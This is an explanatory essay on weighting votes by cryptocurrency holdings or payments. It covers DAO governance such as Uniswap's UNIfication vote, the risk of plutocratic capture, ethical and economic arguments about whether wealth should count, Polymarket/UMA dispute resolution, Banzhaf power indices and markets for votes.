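# Weighting votes by cryptocurrency payments: the problem of bought influence, quadratic voting and other alternatives

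## How a payment can count as a vote

In a payment-weighted vote, each voter's weight depends on how much money they have paid, hold or have locked up. Some online communities use such votes to decide how to spend a shared fund or change the software they run on, and some discussion sites use them to decide which posts appear at the top. The money is usually a cryptocurrency, because software can count it without a bank or an election office. In the simplest version, each coin gives one vote, so a member with a hundred times as many coins has a hundred times as many votes. Critics object that this gives control to the rich and have proposed several other rules. The best known is quadratic voting, under which casting v votes on an issue costs v squared.

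The designer of such a vote has to decide whether money should count and, if so, which weighting rule to use (the function that turns an amount of money into a number of votes). The designer also has to expect cheating, since a vote over a fund worth millions gives people a financial reason to cheat.

### Wallets, tokens and DAOs

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions shared by many computers, with no central operator. People use it through accounts, each of which is little more than a pair of cryptographic keys. The owner signs transactions with a private key, and anyone else can check the signature. The ethereum.org guide *Ethereum accounts* explains that software generates the private key at random and that creating an ordinary account is free. The owner doesn't have to give a name. A wallet is the application people use to access an account, but people who write about voting usually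 use the word to mean the account itself.

Ethereum and similar blockchains also run programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can issue a token, a tradable unit whose ownership the ledger tracks, and the issuer can attach voting rights to it. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that uses smart contracts to control its funds and rules. Its smart contract holds the treasury, and nobody can spend from it without the group's approval, according to another ethereum.org guide, *What is a DAO?*. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) puts the treasuries of the major DAOs at more than $8 billion. Most DAOs decide by token voting, in which each token gives its holder one vote. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) describes a yes-or-no ballot on that principle as the most common scheme.

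### The life of a proposal

Uniswap is a set of smart contracts through which people exchange one cryptocurrency for another. Holders of a token called UNI govern it. In November 2025, Uniswap's founder, Hayden Adams, and Ken Ng and Devin Walsh of the Uniswap Foundation proposed a package of changes called UNIfication. They wanted the protocol to take a share of trading fees and use it to reduce the supply of UNI. They also wanted to destroy 100 million UNI from the treasury immediately.

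A UNI token carries no voting power until its holder delegates that power to a wallet, either their own or someone else's. According to Uniswap's *Glossary*, the tokens stay where they are, and the holder can change the delegation at any time. Designers introduced delegation for holders who tire of following every proposal, but according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), it often makes voting power more unequal.

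Under Uniswap's *Governance Process*, last updated in April 2026, a proposal spends at least seven days on a public forum and then five days in a non-binding trial poll, where it needs 10 million votes in favour. A wallet with at least 1 million delegated UNI can then submit the real proposal, which is executable code. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examine the voting systems of 48 DAOs and describe such thresholds as a defence against spam. Only two of the 48 let anyone make a proposal.

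Two days then pass before voting opens. Without this delay, Pahari and colleagues point out, someone could buy tokens and launch a proposal almost simultaneously, leaving other holders little time to react. The software fixes voting power with a snapshot, a record of who held which tokens at a given moment and to whom they had delegated them. OpenZeppelin's *How to set up on-chain governance*, the manual for a widely used voting program, explains that the program reads past balances instead of current ones because otherwise a holder could vote, send the tokens to a second wallet and vote with them again.

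Voting on UNIfication ran from 19 to 25 December 2025, according to The Block's *'Vote before Christmas or end up on Santa's naughty list'* (2025). Voters had to approve eight instructions in code, whatever the accompanying text promised, and some read the code first. In the forum thread *UNIfication Proposal*, one reviewer published a simulation of the instructions and pointed out that the company Uniswap Labs could claim 5 million UNI on 1 January. The governance team of L2BEAT, a research group, compared the instructions with the published specification before voting in favour.

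Voters cast more than 125 million UNI for the proposal and 742 against, according to The Block's *Uniswap governance passes major 'UNIfication' proposal; 100 million token burn imminent* (2025). That exceeded the quorum, the minimum number of votes needed for a valid result, which at Uniswap is 40 million votes in favour. OpenZeppelin's manual gives 4 percent of all tokens as the usual quorum and includes abstentions in the count. A quorum prevents a handful of voters from changing the rules while everyone else is not paying attention.

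After a proposal passes, it enters a timelock, a compulsory delay before execution, which was two days in this case. During the delay, people who dislike the decision can withdraw their money. Afterwards, anyone can trigger the code. The first of the eight instructions sent the 100 million UNI to an address meant to take them permanently out of use, and no Uniswap officer had to agree to carry it out. Nine of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, however, execute a proposal as soon as it passes.

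Members of half of the 48 DAOs vote on a website called Snapshot rather than on the blockchain. According to *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026), the site computes each voter's weight from token balances on the blockchain but stores the votes elsewhere. This saves voters the transaction fee, but they depend on a few trusted members, who usually control a joint wallet, to carry out the result, and those members can refuse.

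### What the voter gives up

The people behind those 125 million votes gave up no UNI by voting. Only voting by token balance works this way. The three other ways a payment can count as a vote cost the voter more.

A voter who pays a fee does not get it back. Lotusia, a social network, ranks posts by the number of coins that users have destroyed on their behalf, so no one receives the money. More often the site or its community keeps it. Stacker News, a discussion forum that runs on bitcoin, charges for posting. The March 2025 version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* set out a fee that rises tenfold with each further post within ten minutes, from 10 satoshis (the smallest unit of bitcoin) to 100 and then 1,000. Readers can also pay to push a post down.

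A tip goes to the author of a post and also raises the post's rank. The tipper loses the full amount here too, but an author who tips his own post from a second account gets the money back. For this reason Stacker News withholds 30 percent of each tip. Of 100 satoshis, the author receives 70, the founder of that section of the forum 21, and a pool of daily rewards for contributors 9. Promoting one's own post with 100 satoshis therefore costs 30, or only 9 for the section's founder, who also recovers the founder's share. Anyone who earns a lot from the daily rewards may recover a little more. A designer who ranks posts by tips has to set the withheld share according to how much of it a self-promoter could recover at most.

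When votes are weighted by token balance, voters spend nothing to vote, apart from a transaction fee on some systems. They had to acquire the tokens and they bear the risk that the price falls, but they would bear that risk even if they didn't vote. The risk can also be brief, because a snapshot of balances fixes their voting power, and holders of a freely tradable token can sell it a minute later.

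The remaining possibility is locking, in which the voter hands tokens to a smart contract that returns all of them after a set time. Until then, the voter cannot sell or lend them, however the price moves. If lending tokens earned 5 percent a year, locking 1,000 of them for a year would cost the voter 50 tokens in lost interest, plus the value of being free to sell during that year.

Spending coins on a vote gives evidence of preference intensity, meaning how much the voter cares about the outcome. Someone who destroys 100 coins to promote a post wanted it promoted at least as much as anything else those coins would have bought. Voting with a balance of 100 coins shows the voter's wealth but not how much they care, because the same 100 votes are available on every question, important or trivial. Even spending is an imprecise measure of intensity, since 100 coins matter more to a poor voter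 than to a rich one.

### Why designers turned to money

An open network has no list of members, so if every wallet had one vote, a person could outvote a community of 100 by opening 101 wallets, which a short program would do in seconds. Ordinary discussion sites have the same problem with likes and upvotes. Stacker News defends its tips by arguing that bots can produce any number of likes and upvotes because they are free. Lotusia's *Why We Built Our Own Ranking Algorithm* concludes that the number of wallets behind a post must have no direct effect on its rank.

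Coins are harder to multiply than accounts. Balietti and colleagues describe blockchains as an answer to double-spending, which is a problem because a digital coin is as easy to copy as any other file. A ledger that stops people from spending a coin twice also lets software count it only once. If each coin gives one vote, 1,000 coins give 1,000 votes whether they are in a single wallet or spread across 100 wallets with 10 coins each. Splitting, which means dividing one person's money among several accounts to gain votes, therefore has no effect under this rule, though it works under rules that favour small balances.

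Weighting votes by payment also means the founders don't have to decide who belongs. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, argued in 2021 against relying on coin voting, as Dale reported in *Tokens Don't Make a Democracy*. But he wrote that it is attractive because it "feels credibly neutral", since anyone can buy coins. This is a real advantage over the obvious alternative, an identity check, which needs somebody trusted to run it.

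A payment proves only that the coins exist and that whoever signed the transaction controls them. It does not show how many people the wallet represents or whether the coins are borrowed.

### One member against ninety-nine

A community of 100 members might share a fund and give each member one vote per coin. If 99 members hold 10 coins each and one holds 1,000, the large holder has 1,000 votes and the others have 990 combined. The large holder can outvote the other 99 members by ten votes, even if all of them vote together.

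Uniswap's rules would not help the 99 small holders. If they all delegated their 10 coins to one representative, that representative would have 990 votes against the large holder's 1,000. The large holder could meet a quorum of 4 percent (80 of the 1,990 coins) alone, and even a quorum of half the coins. A timelock would give the others time to leave with whatever they can withdraw, but the decision would stand. The 99 own 49.7 percent of the coins but cannot influence any outcome that the large holder cares about. The large holder also keeps all 1,000 coins after winning, and so can win every later vote. If members had to spend their coins to vote, the large holder would have to spend 991 to beat the others' 990 and would have only 9 left for the next question.

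Full turnout is unlikely. Bennett and colleagues put participation in a typical DAO vote at about 5 percent of the tokens in circulation. If 5 percent of the 99 voted, five people would have a combined 50 coins against 1,000.

Real DAOs are close to this picture. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) reports data collected in October 2026 on 52 DAOs. The median share of delegated votes was about 42 percent for the largest delegate and about 98 percent for the ten largest combined. A delegate with 42 percent loses a majority vote only if more than 72 percent of the other delegated votes go the opposite way. In about two-thirds of the DAOs where votes could be compared with a quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. Delegates are not necessarily large holders, since they may be voting with tokens that belong to thousands of other people, who can take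 the votes back. But one person may control several of the wallets in the data, in which case power is more concentrated than the figures suggest.

Suppose the large holder proposes a payment from the shared fund that is worth 100 coins to the large holder and costs each of the other 99 members 5 coins. The group would lose the equivalent of 395 coins overall, and every other member opposes the proposal, but it passes by 1,000 votes to 990. This is plutocratic capture, in which those with the most money control a collective decision against the interests of the rest. The rule worked as written, without any fake accounts, bribes or software faults. The money-equals-votes problem is that one vote per coin makes the outcome depend on how many coins each side holds, regardless of how many people are on each side or how strong their preferences are. Counting wallets instead of coins would defeat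 the proposal by 99 to 1, but the large holder could then open another 99 wallets and win by 100 to 99.

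## Deciding whether wealth should count at all

Whether payment-weighted voting is fundamentally flawed depends on what the vote is for. A large holder who wins by 1,000 coins to 990 has not necessarily wronged anyone. If the 100 members were shareholders in a company, most people would accept that half of the shares carry half of the votes, and would object only to the payment from the common fund. If they were neighbours choosing rules for their street, most people would object to weighting votes by coins at all.

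People may vote to manage an asset they own, to settle a matter that affects their whole group, or to judge a fact or the quality of a post. Some sites charge for posting only to keep out spam, and paying that fee is not really voting. One vote can also serve two purposes. For example, when UNI holders set trading fees, they manage their own asset and decide what other people pay to trade.

### Willingness to pay is not welfare

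The case for letting money count starts from the fact that some voters care more about the outcome than others. Posner and Weyl object in *Voting Squared* that majority rule does not give proportional weight to people with stronger interests. If 51 people mildly prefer an option that would ruin the other 49, majority rule selects it. If people could buy votes, the 49 could show how much they stand to lose.

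The most a person would pay for an outcome, which economists call willingness to pay, depends on wealth as well as on how much the person cares. Suppose one member of a group has $10 million and 50 others have $10,000 each. Assume that losing 1 percent of one's wealth hurts everyone equally, so a dollar matters 1,000 times as much to a poor member as to the rich one. A proposal would benefit the rich member as much as a 0.1 percent gain in wealth, so that member would pay up to $10,000 for it. It would hurt each of the others as much as a 1 percent loss, so each would pay up to $100 to stop it, or $5,000 in total. The rich member would outbid them two to one, even though each poor member would lose ten times as much welfare as the rich member would gain, and their combined loss would be 500 times the gain.

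Quadratic voting does not solve this if people pay in real money, because they buy votes in proportion to their willingness to pay (a later section derives this). The rich member would buy 100 times as many votes as each of the others, and would win by 100 to 50. Voting by balance is worse, since the rich member would have 1,000 votes to the others' 50.

A head count makes the opposite mistake. Suppose a group has 90 poorer members and 10 richer ones, and a coin matters 20 times as much to the poorer members. A proposal would give each richer member one unit of welfare, and every poorer member opposes it. It does more harm than good if each poorer member would lose more than 0.11 units (10 divided by 90), but a head count rejects it even if they would lose less. If votes are bought in proportion to willingness to pay, the proposal fails only when each poorer member would lose more than 2.2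 units, which is 20 times the correct threshold. Bought votes would therefore pass the proposal at losses between 0.11 and 2.2 units, where a head count is right to reject it.

These errors arise because the issue divides rich from poor. If both groups held the same mix of opinions, the extra weight of the rich would be split between the sides in proportion to their support, and priced votes would do better than a head count. Payments from a treasury often divide large holders from small ones, but the choice of a logo probably doesn't.

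In principle, a group could charge richer members more per vote, but they could avoid the higher price by splitting their money among several wallets if the software can't tell who owns each one. Another remedy is for the winners to compensate the losers. In the first example, the rich member could pay the other 50 the $5,000 and still come out ahead. But someone has to decide on the compensation, and if the group votes on it by balance, the rich member can vote it down. A DAO usually can't redistribute income through taxes after an unequal decision, as a country can.

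*Redistribution through Markets* (Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour, 2021) finds a similar limit to prices in a model of ordinary markets where a dollar matters more to some buyers and sellers than to others. When there is enough inequality among people on the same side of the market, a controlled price with rationing can produce more welfare than the competitive price. The paper studies goods, not votes, but its reasoning favours a low price with a cap on purchases over an open auction for influence.

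### Goods that money should not buy

Some people would object to priced votes even if the price could correct for wealth, because they don't think a say in common decisions should be for sale. In *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, the economist James Tobin (1970) used the term "specific egalitarianism" for the view that certain goods, such as votes, should be distributed more equally than income. He accepted that both buyer and seller would consider themselves better off after a sale of votes, but he still defended the ban on such sales because the legitimacy of the political process depends on it.

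Michael Walzer (1983) argues in *Spheres of Justice* that different goods should be distributed on different grounds. He accepts large fortunes as long as their owners cannot convert them into political power. Debra Satz (2010), in *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, asks whether the parties to a trade are vulnerable or poorly informed, and whether the trade does extreme harm to individuals or to people's standing as equals. A market in votes fails these tests mainly because it harms people's standing as equals.

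None of this requires everyone to have equal influence on every decision. If all members had the same wealth and one bought more votes because she cared more, the others would have little reason to complain, since they could have done the same. A poor member doesn't have the same opportunity as a rich one. As the gap in wealth grows, voting becomes too expensive for the poor member, who at the extreme effectively has no vote. It is not obvious how large the gap must be before the arrangement becomes unfair.

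Defenders reply that the rich already buy influence through lobbying and campaign donations. Posner and Weyl argue that open purchases of votes could replace some of this. That is possible, but we would need evidence that the rich would give up their other methods once they could also buy votes. A community that writes the advantage of wealth into its rules also tells its members that they are not meant to have an equal say.

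The objection is strongest when people cannot easily escape a decision, as citizens of a country usually can't, and weaker for a small discussion site, whose users can leave if they dislike the rules. The objection is to weighting votes by money, not to unequal votes as such, so a group can avoid it by giving every member an equal budget of voice credits that nobody can buy.

### The case for owners

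Token holders lose money when a DAO makes a bad decision, and those with the most tokens lose the most. Large holders therefore have a reason to study proposals, while someone with one vote and nothing at stake has little reason to read them. Holders who disagree with the majority can sell their tokens. Giving each person one vote would let people with almost nothing invested spend the money of those who invested a lot, and people who expected that would not invest.

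Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1988), in *One Share-One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, also offered a theory of why votes should be proportional to shares. They asked which voting structure best protects a company's shareholders when rivals compete for control. Suppose a company is worth 100, and a rival would reduce its value to 80 by running it badly but would extract a private benefit of 8. Suppose also that shareholders won't sell for less than their shares are now worth. If each share has one vote, the rival must pay 50 for half of the shares, which will then be worth 40. The loss of 10 exceeds the benefit of 8, so the rival stays away. If all the votes belong to a special class of shares with a claim to only a tenth of the profits, the rival can buy the whole class for 10. Those shares will then be worth 8, so the rival loses 2 on them but gains the private benefit of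 8, making a profit of 6 while the other shareholders lose 18.

Milton Harris and Artur Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, likewise found that one share, one vote with simple majority rule is best for society, although a company's founders can sometimes raise more money by selling voting rights separately from rights to profits. In both analyses, the danger comes from votes whose holders bear little of the financial consequences.

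Token voters often have little stake in what the DAO earns. Until UNIfication, UNI holders voted on Uniswap's rules without receiving any of its trading fees. Delegates who own few tokens lose little if the price collapses. The theory supports token voting only where voters own the tokens they vote with and those tokens entitle them to a share of the DAO's earnings.

Even then, ownership is a weak defence against self-dealing. A holder with a share s of the tokens who moves an amount D from the treasury to a private wallet gains D and loses about sD as the tokens fall in value. The net gain is about (1 − s)D, which is positive for anyone who owns less than all the tokens. A holder with half of them comes out about 50 coins ahead for every 100 taken, and would even support spending 100 on something useless to the group if it brought a private benefit of 51. In many countries, minority shareholders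 can sue when a controlling owner does this to a company, but a smart contract has no such rule unless someone writes one into it.

The freedom to sell also gives token holders only limited protection. Once a harmful proposal looks likely to pass, buyers offer less for the token, so holders who sell then still bear the loss. Leaving protects holders best when they can withdraw their share of the treasury at its value before the proposal.

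### People who hold no tokens

Buterin, in *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, raises a different objection: token holders are only one of the groups that a protocol affects. Traders, borrowers and developers may hold no tokens at all. Coin voting gives power to a single group, and especially to its richest members, who have reason to raise the token price even by overcharging everyone else. Those rich members may also be investment funds with tokens in competing or connected projects, and vote with those in mind. Buterin adds that a few large holders organise more easily than thousands of small ones, each of whom gains little from the effort. (His argument about bribery belongs with the sale of votes.)

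Customers of ordinary companies don't vote either, and few people think supermarket shoppers should elect the board. Shoppers can go elsewhere, and consumer law protects them if they cannot. The comparison holds for an exchange with many close competitors, but not for a protocol that other software depends on or a loan contract that a borrower cannot quickly leave. The argument for letting owners decide therefore covers decisions whose losses would fall on the owners, but not a decision to profit from users who cannot easily leave.

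Buterin has since extended his doubts to the alternatives. In a March 2026 post, quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Questions the "Democracy" of Web3 Governance*, he called for rethinking "when, and how, it makes sense" to build "democratic things". These included voting in DAOs, quadratic funding, and ballots in which people prove their eligibility with a passport. So a designer who concludes that wealth should not count still has to ask whether the matter needs a vote.

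### Judging a fact

When there is a right answer, fairness among voters matters less than accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each equally likely beforehand, and voters make their mistakes independently. If a voter is right with probability p, a "yes" from that voter multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each voter's weight is

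w = log(p/(1 − p)).

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush (1982) established this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0.20 for a voter who is right 55 percent of the time, 0.41 at 60 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. A voter who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of their vote is usually right.

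Wealth does not appear in the formula. It could stand in for p, the probability that a voter is right, if richer voters were better informed, but weights based on wealth would still be far too unequal. To deserve 100 times the weight of a voter who is right 55 percent of the time, a large holder would have to be wrong only about once in 500 million questions.

Concentrated power also wastes what the other voters know. If one voter has a majority of the tokens and is right 60 percent of the time, the group is right 60 percent of the time. If 101 voters with equal weight decide independently and each is right only 55 percent of the time, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. If they all copy one influential person, they are only as accurate as that person. If they decide independently but each is right only 45 percent of the time, their majority is right about 16 percent of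 the time.

### How token holders settle bets on Polymarket

Polymarket is a site where people bet cryptocurrency on real events. Its software can pay winners automatically but cannot determine who won an election. For that it relies on UMA, a protocol whose token holders make the final decision in disputes. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and anyone then has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a bond as well (Fortune, 2024). After a second challenge, UMA token holders vote on the question (The Defiant, 2026).

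UMA rewards voters who side with the winning answer and penalises those who don't, as DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* explains. The designers hoped that voters would report the truth because each would expect the others to do the same. But a voter who believes the answer is no, and expects a large bloc to make yes win, earns more by voting yes. Votes are then no longer independent, which removes the main advantage of asking many people.

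In March 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether Donald Trump would secure an agreement on rare earth minerals with Ukraine by the end of the month. The $7 million market paid out on "yes" on 25 March, although no deal had been confirmed. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*, one large holder allegedly used three wallets to cast 5 million UMA tokens, about a quarter of the votes. The holder still needed a third of the remaining votes for a majority, but anyone who expected the bloc to win had a financial reason to join it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* reported that Polymarket admitted the market had resolved "against the expectations of our users" but refused refunds. Polymarket also defended the voting process, according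 to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025).

Later that year, Polymarket and UMA changed who could propose outcomes. *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a contract that Polymarket would manage, while UMA holders would continue to decide disputes. UMA now requires proposers on restricted markets to have made at least five proposals in the past six months and to be more than 95 percent accurate. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports 99.7 percent accuracy for the first approved group and 85.8 percent for everyone else. The optimal formula would give the approved proposers about 3.2 times the weight of the others. However, the comparison is biased in their favor, because most had to show high accuracy over the same three months to get on the list.

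UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent in the first month. The fall in disputes did not last. According to Outlook Money, UMA holders settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier, and the 230 contracts had more than $1 billion in trading volume.

The final vote still depends on wealth and on a small number of wallets. According to DeFi Rate, Bloomberg found that nine wallets accounted for about half of all the UMA tokens voted on Polymarket disputes over three years. Bloomberg also found that these wallets had "essentially always voted together", so they supplied little more independent judgement than a single wallet would have.

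Many of the voters who judge disputed markets also bet on them. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 disputed markets and found voters with active bets in 36 of them, and in every case they voted in line with their bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation, which The Defiant summarised, found a voter with a financial stake in only about one dispute in five. The two figures are too far apart for either to be a reliable rate. A vote that matches a bet does not prove dishonesty, since a person who sincerely believes the answer is no will bet on no and vote for it. But outsiders cannot tell a sincere vote from a self-interested one, which is why courts remove judges who have money on a case.

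Checking facts can't settle some disputes. In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement, but a $345 million Polymarket market required a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Weighting votes by accuracy helps little when the question is what a word in a contract means. Bettors then need a published interpretation and a judge with no stake in it. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026), published in July, reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

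### Ranking posts and keeping out spam

Money is a poor measure of a post's quality because a ranking based on payments reflects who profits from attention. An advertiser who expects to earn $50 from the top position will pay up to $50 for it, while a reader who enjoyed a post may pay a few cents.

In the forum thread *Can you use money as the only moderator of a forum?*, a Stacker News user repeats the site's usual argument that charging users deters spam and bots, and adds that paid posts and upvotes keep moderators from burning out. Others reply that the system would amplify the opinions of the rich, and that their own disabled and working-class friends could not afford to take part. One points out that spammers already pay to send spam, so a fee stops them only if it exceeds what they earn.

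That last reply gives a way to set the fee. A charge of 1 cent per post stops a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent from each, but not a fraudster who earns $1. It costs a member who writes five posts a day about $18 a year. A refundable deposit can be higher because honest members get it back, though someone then has to decide who forfeits it. Either charge can work as a gate without affecting rank, because everyone pays the same amount and paying more buys nothing extra.

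### A verdict for each purpose

When owners decide about their own asset, wealth should count in proportion to the stake, as long as the voters bear the financial consequences. Holders should not vote on payments to themselves. Under that rule, the large holder's proposal in the group of 100 would have failed by 990 votes to none. However, the rule is hard to enforce when wallets are anonymous. If a decision can hurt users who cannot leave, the owners' vote should be subject to limits that token holders cannot raise alone, such as a maximum fee.

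Wealth should not count when members decide a matter they share. They should have equal votes or, if the strength of their preferences matters, equal budgets of voice credits. Both require the group to know who its members are, and a group that cannot establish this should put fewer decisions to a vote.

When people vote on facts, each vote should be weighted by the voter's record of accuracy, and people with a bet on the answer should not decide it. Money is useful here as a bond that proposers can lose if they are careless. When people rank posts, the amount paid should have no influence, because counting it favours whoever profits most from being seen. A small fee or deposit is a reasonable defence against spam on a site whose members can all afford it.

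## Measuring how much power money buys

Power rarely rises in proportion to votes, so even a group that wants wealth to count should know how much power a given holding brings. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, offers ways to calculate this.

### What weighted votes give up

In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May worked out which conditions single out majority rule when a group chooses between two options. Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey (2012), in *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes*, state the result briefly: majority rule is the only rule that is anonymous, neutral and monotonic. A rule is anonymous if the result depends only on how many people vote each way, so that two voters can swap ballots without changing it. It is neutral if it treats the two options alike, so that the result flips when every voter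 switches sides. It is monotonic if extra support never hurts an option. (May's own version of this condition also requires one extra vote to break a tie.)

Voting by balance breaks anonymity. In the community of 100, if the large holder votes yes and everyone else votes no, the proposal passes by 1,000 votes to 990. If the large holder then swaps ballots with one small holder, there is still one yes ballot, but the proposal fails by 10 votes to 1,980. Voting by balance still meets the other two conditions. Adding a quorum of votes in favour, such as Uniswap's, breaks neutrality as well, because it makes change harder than leaving things as they are.

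A defender of token voting could correctly reply that the theorem applies just as well to coins. If each coin is a voter, two coins can swap votes without changing the result, and one vote per coin is majority rule among coins. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether to count coins or people. Breaking anonymity can also be justified, as when a system weights votes by each voter's record of accuracy. But a designer who gives up anonymity needs a reason to treat voters differently.

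### From votes to power

Suppose four people hold 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent of the tokens, and a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. The largest holder has twice as many votes as each of the others but three times as much power, according to a measure that the American lawyer John Banzhaf published in 1965.

Banzhaf counted the cases in which a voter is critical, meaning that a group of voters has enough votes to win but would lose if that voter left. If η<sub>i</sub> is the number of groups in which voter i is critical, the Banzhaf index is that voter's share of all such cases:

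β<sub>i</sub> = η<sub>i</sub> / (η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + … + η<sub>n</sub>).

The largest holder is A, and the others are B, C and D. A is critical in six winning groups: AB, AC, AD, ABC, ABD and ACD. A is not critical when all four vote together, because the other three have 60 percent between them. B is critical only in AB and BCD, and C and D are also critical in two groups each. The holders are critical 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 times in total, so A has 50 percent of the power and each of the others has 16.7 percent.

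If A had 51 percent of the votes, A would be critical in every winning group and nobody else would be critical in any. A would have all the power, and the remaining 49 percent of the votes could not change any outcome. The large holder in the community of 100 is in this position with 50.3 percent.

A person with a tiny holding can also have far more power than their share of the votes. If three people hold 49, 49 and 2 percent, any two of them together have a majority, so each has a third of the power.

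Voting power depends on the threshold for passing a proposal as well as on token holdings. If the group of four required a two-thirds majority, A's index would fall to 40 percent and everyone else's would rise to 20 percent, matching their shares of the tokens. A would need two allies instead of one to pass a proposal, but would gain a veto because the other three hold only 60 percent of the tokens.

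The same counts give the probability that a voter decides the outcome when everyone else votes at random. If B, C and D each toss a coin, A's vote settles the result in six of the eight possible cases. B's vote settles it in only two of eight when A, C and D toss coins. A large holder gains most when the other tokens are spread among many people. If one person holds 10 percent and 90 others hold 1 percent each, the large holder decides about 71 percent of random votes, and each small holder about 5 percent.

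Real voters have reasons for their choices, whereas the index treats each vote as a coin toss. If the holder of 10 percent proposed a payment to himself, the other 90 would all have reason to object, and they would win by 90 to 10 if they all voted. The index measures voting power under a rule before anyone knows who agrees with whom, so it can help compare rules but can't predict a particular vote.

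### How low turnout multiplies a holding

Most token holders do not vote. If all the others together cast 5 percent of all tokens, someone with slightly more than 5 percent can outvote them even when they are unanimous. Usually a smaller holding is enough, because the others disagree. If they split 60 to 40, the two sides differ by only 1 percent of all tokens, and a holder with a little more than that can choose the winner. In general, if the others cast a share t of all tokens and a fraction p of their votes goes one way, a holder can decide the outcome with a share larger than

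t × |2p − 1|.

A quorum restrains a holder only if it is larger than that holder's share. A quorum of 20 percent would stop someone with 5 percent from passing a proposal alone, but at ordinary turnout it would also block every other proposal. In 11 of the 54 DAOs that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the quorum was larger than all the votes then delegated, so nobody could pass anything until more holders delegated their tokens.

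Small holders have sensible reasons not to vote. The transaction fee for voting on the blockchain is about the same whether the voter has ten tokens or ten million, and a small holder is much less likely to affect the result. Pahari and colleagues found that more people voted in Uniswap's trial polls, which are free, than in its binding votes, which carry a fee.

Reading proposals also takes time. In *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, Tchuente (2026) followed 136 DAOs from 2020 to 2022 and found that the number of voters stopped keeping up with the number of proposals at about nine proposals a quarter. Below that point, a 10 percent increase in proposals went with about 11 percent more active voters, and above it with only about 6 percent more. Tchuente suggests that members can monitor only a limited number of proposals. However, he counted anyone who voted at least once in a quarter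 as active, so the slowdown could also mean that the most interested members had already voted that quarter.

### When people can trade votes openly

Majority rule counts votes equally, regardless of how much each voter cares about the outcome. Economists have long suggested that a market for votes might correct this by letting people who care little sell their votes to people who care a lot. Each sale would leave both the buyer and the seller better off, but it would also affect everyone else.

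Casella and colleagues illustrate vote buying with three voters. Maud and Mary prefer one option, which is worth 10 to Maud and 12 to Mary, while Eve prefers the other, which is worth 30 to her. Under majority rule, Maud and Mary gain 22 between them and Eve gains nothing. If Eve bought both of their votes for 13 each, all three would be better off than under majority rule. But she needs only one vote, and if she buys Maud's for 11, the price covers Maud's loss of 10 while Mary loses 12 and receives nothing.

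Here the group still gains 8. If Eve's option were worth only 15 to her, she would still gain 4 from the sale and Maud would gain 1, but Mary would again lose 12, so the group would be 7 worse off.

A vote market can also lack a price at which supply equals demand, because once Eve has two votes out of three, Mary's vote is worthless and she would sell it for anything. Casella and colleagues solved this by letting voters choose at random between buying and selling, so that supply equals demand on average. In their model, each member starts with one vote, is equally likely to favour either option and doesn't know what the others want.

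In one equilibrium of a market for votes, everyone except the two members who care most offers to sell. Those two either try to buy a full majority or offer to sell as well, because anything short of a majority is useless to them. Whenever votes are traded, one member gains a majority and decides the outcome alone. If the member who cares most does so at least slightly more than the runner-up, the price of a vote is v/(n + 1), where v is what winning is worth to the runner-up and n is the number of members. The buyer needs (n − 1)/2 extra votes, so complete control costs less than v/2 however large the group is.

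Majority rule does better than a vote market in large groups, because it uses everyone's preferences. With 101 members, each gets their preferred outcome 54 percent of the time under majority rule. Under a dictator, everyone else gets theirs only half the time. By the formula in the paper, the dictator would have to care roughly eight times as much as the average member to make up for that difference. With 501 members, the ratio is about 20. Casella and colleagues prove that majority rule always does better in a large enough group, provided there is a limit to how much anyone cares. If members' values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, it does better in a group of any size. A vote market helps only in small groups where one or two people care far more than the rest.

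A 2009 experiment tested the model with students at the California Institute of Technology. Groups of five or nine traded votes for two minutes before each decision, and everyone began with the same amount of money. Prices started above the predicted level and fell towards it as the students gained experience. In groups of five, one of the two members with the most at stake held a majority in 62.5 percent of rounds, rising to 80 percent in the final set. In groups of nine, where a majority required buying four votes instead of two, this happened in 10 percent of rounds, rising to 20 percent in the final set.

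The experiment covered eight combinations of group size and values. Trading produced significantly higher payoffs than majority rule in one of them and significantly lower payoffs in all four where many members cared strongly. In half of the combinations, payoffs were better than the theory predicted because dictators were rarer. Everyone started with the same amount of money, so unequal wealth cannot explain the losses.

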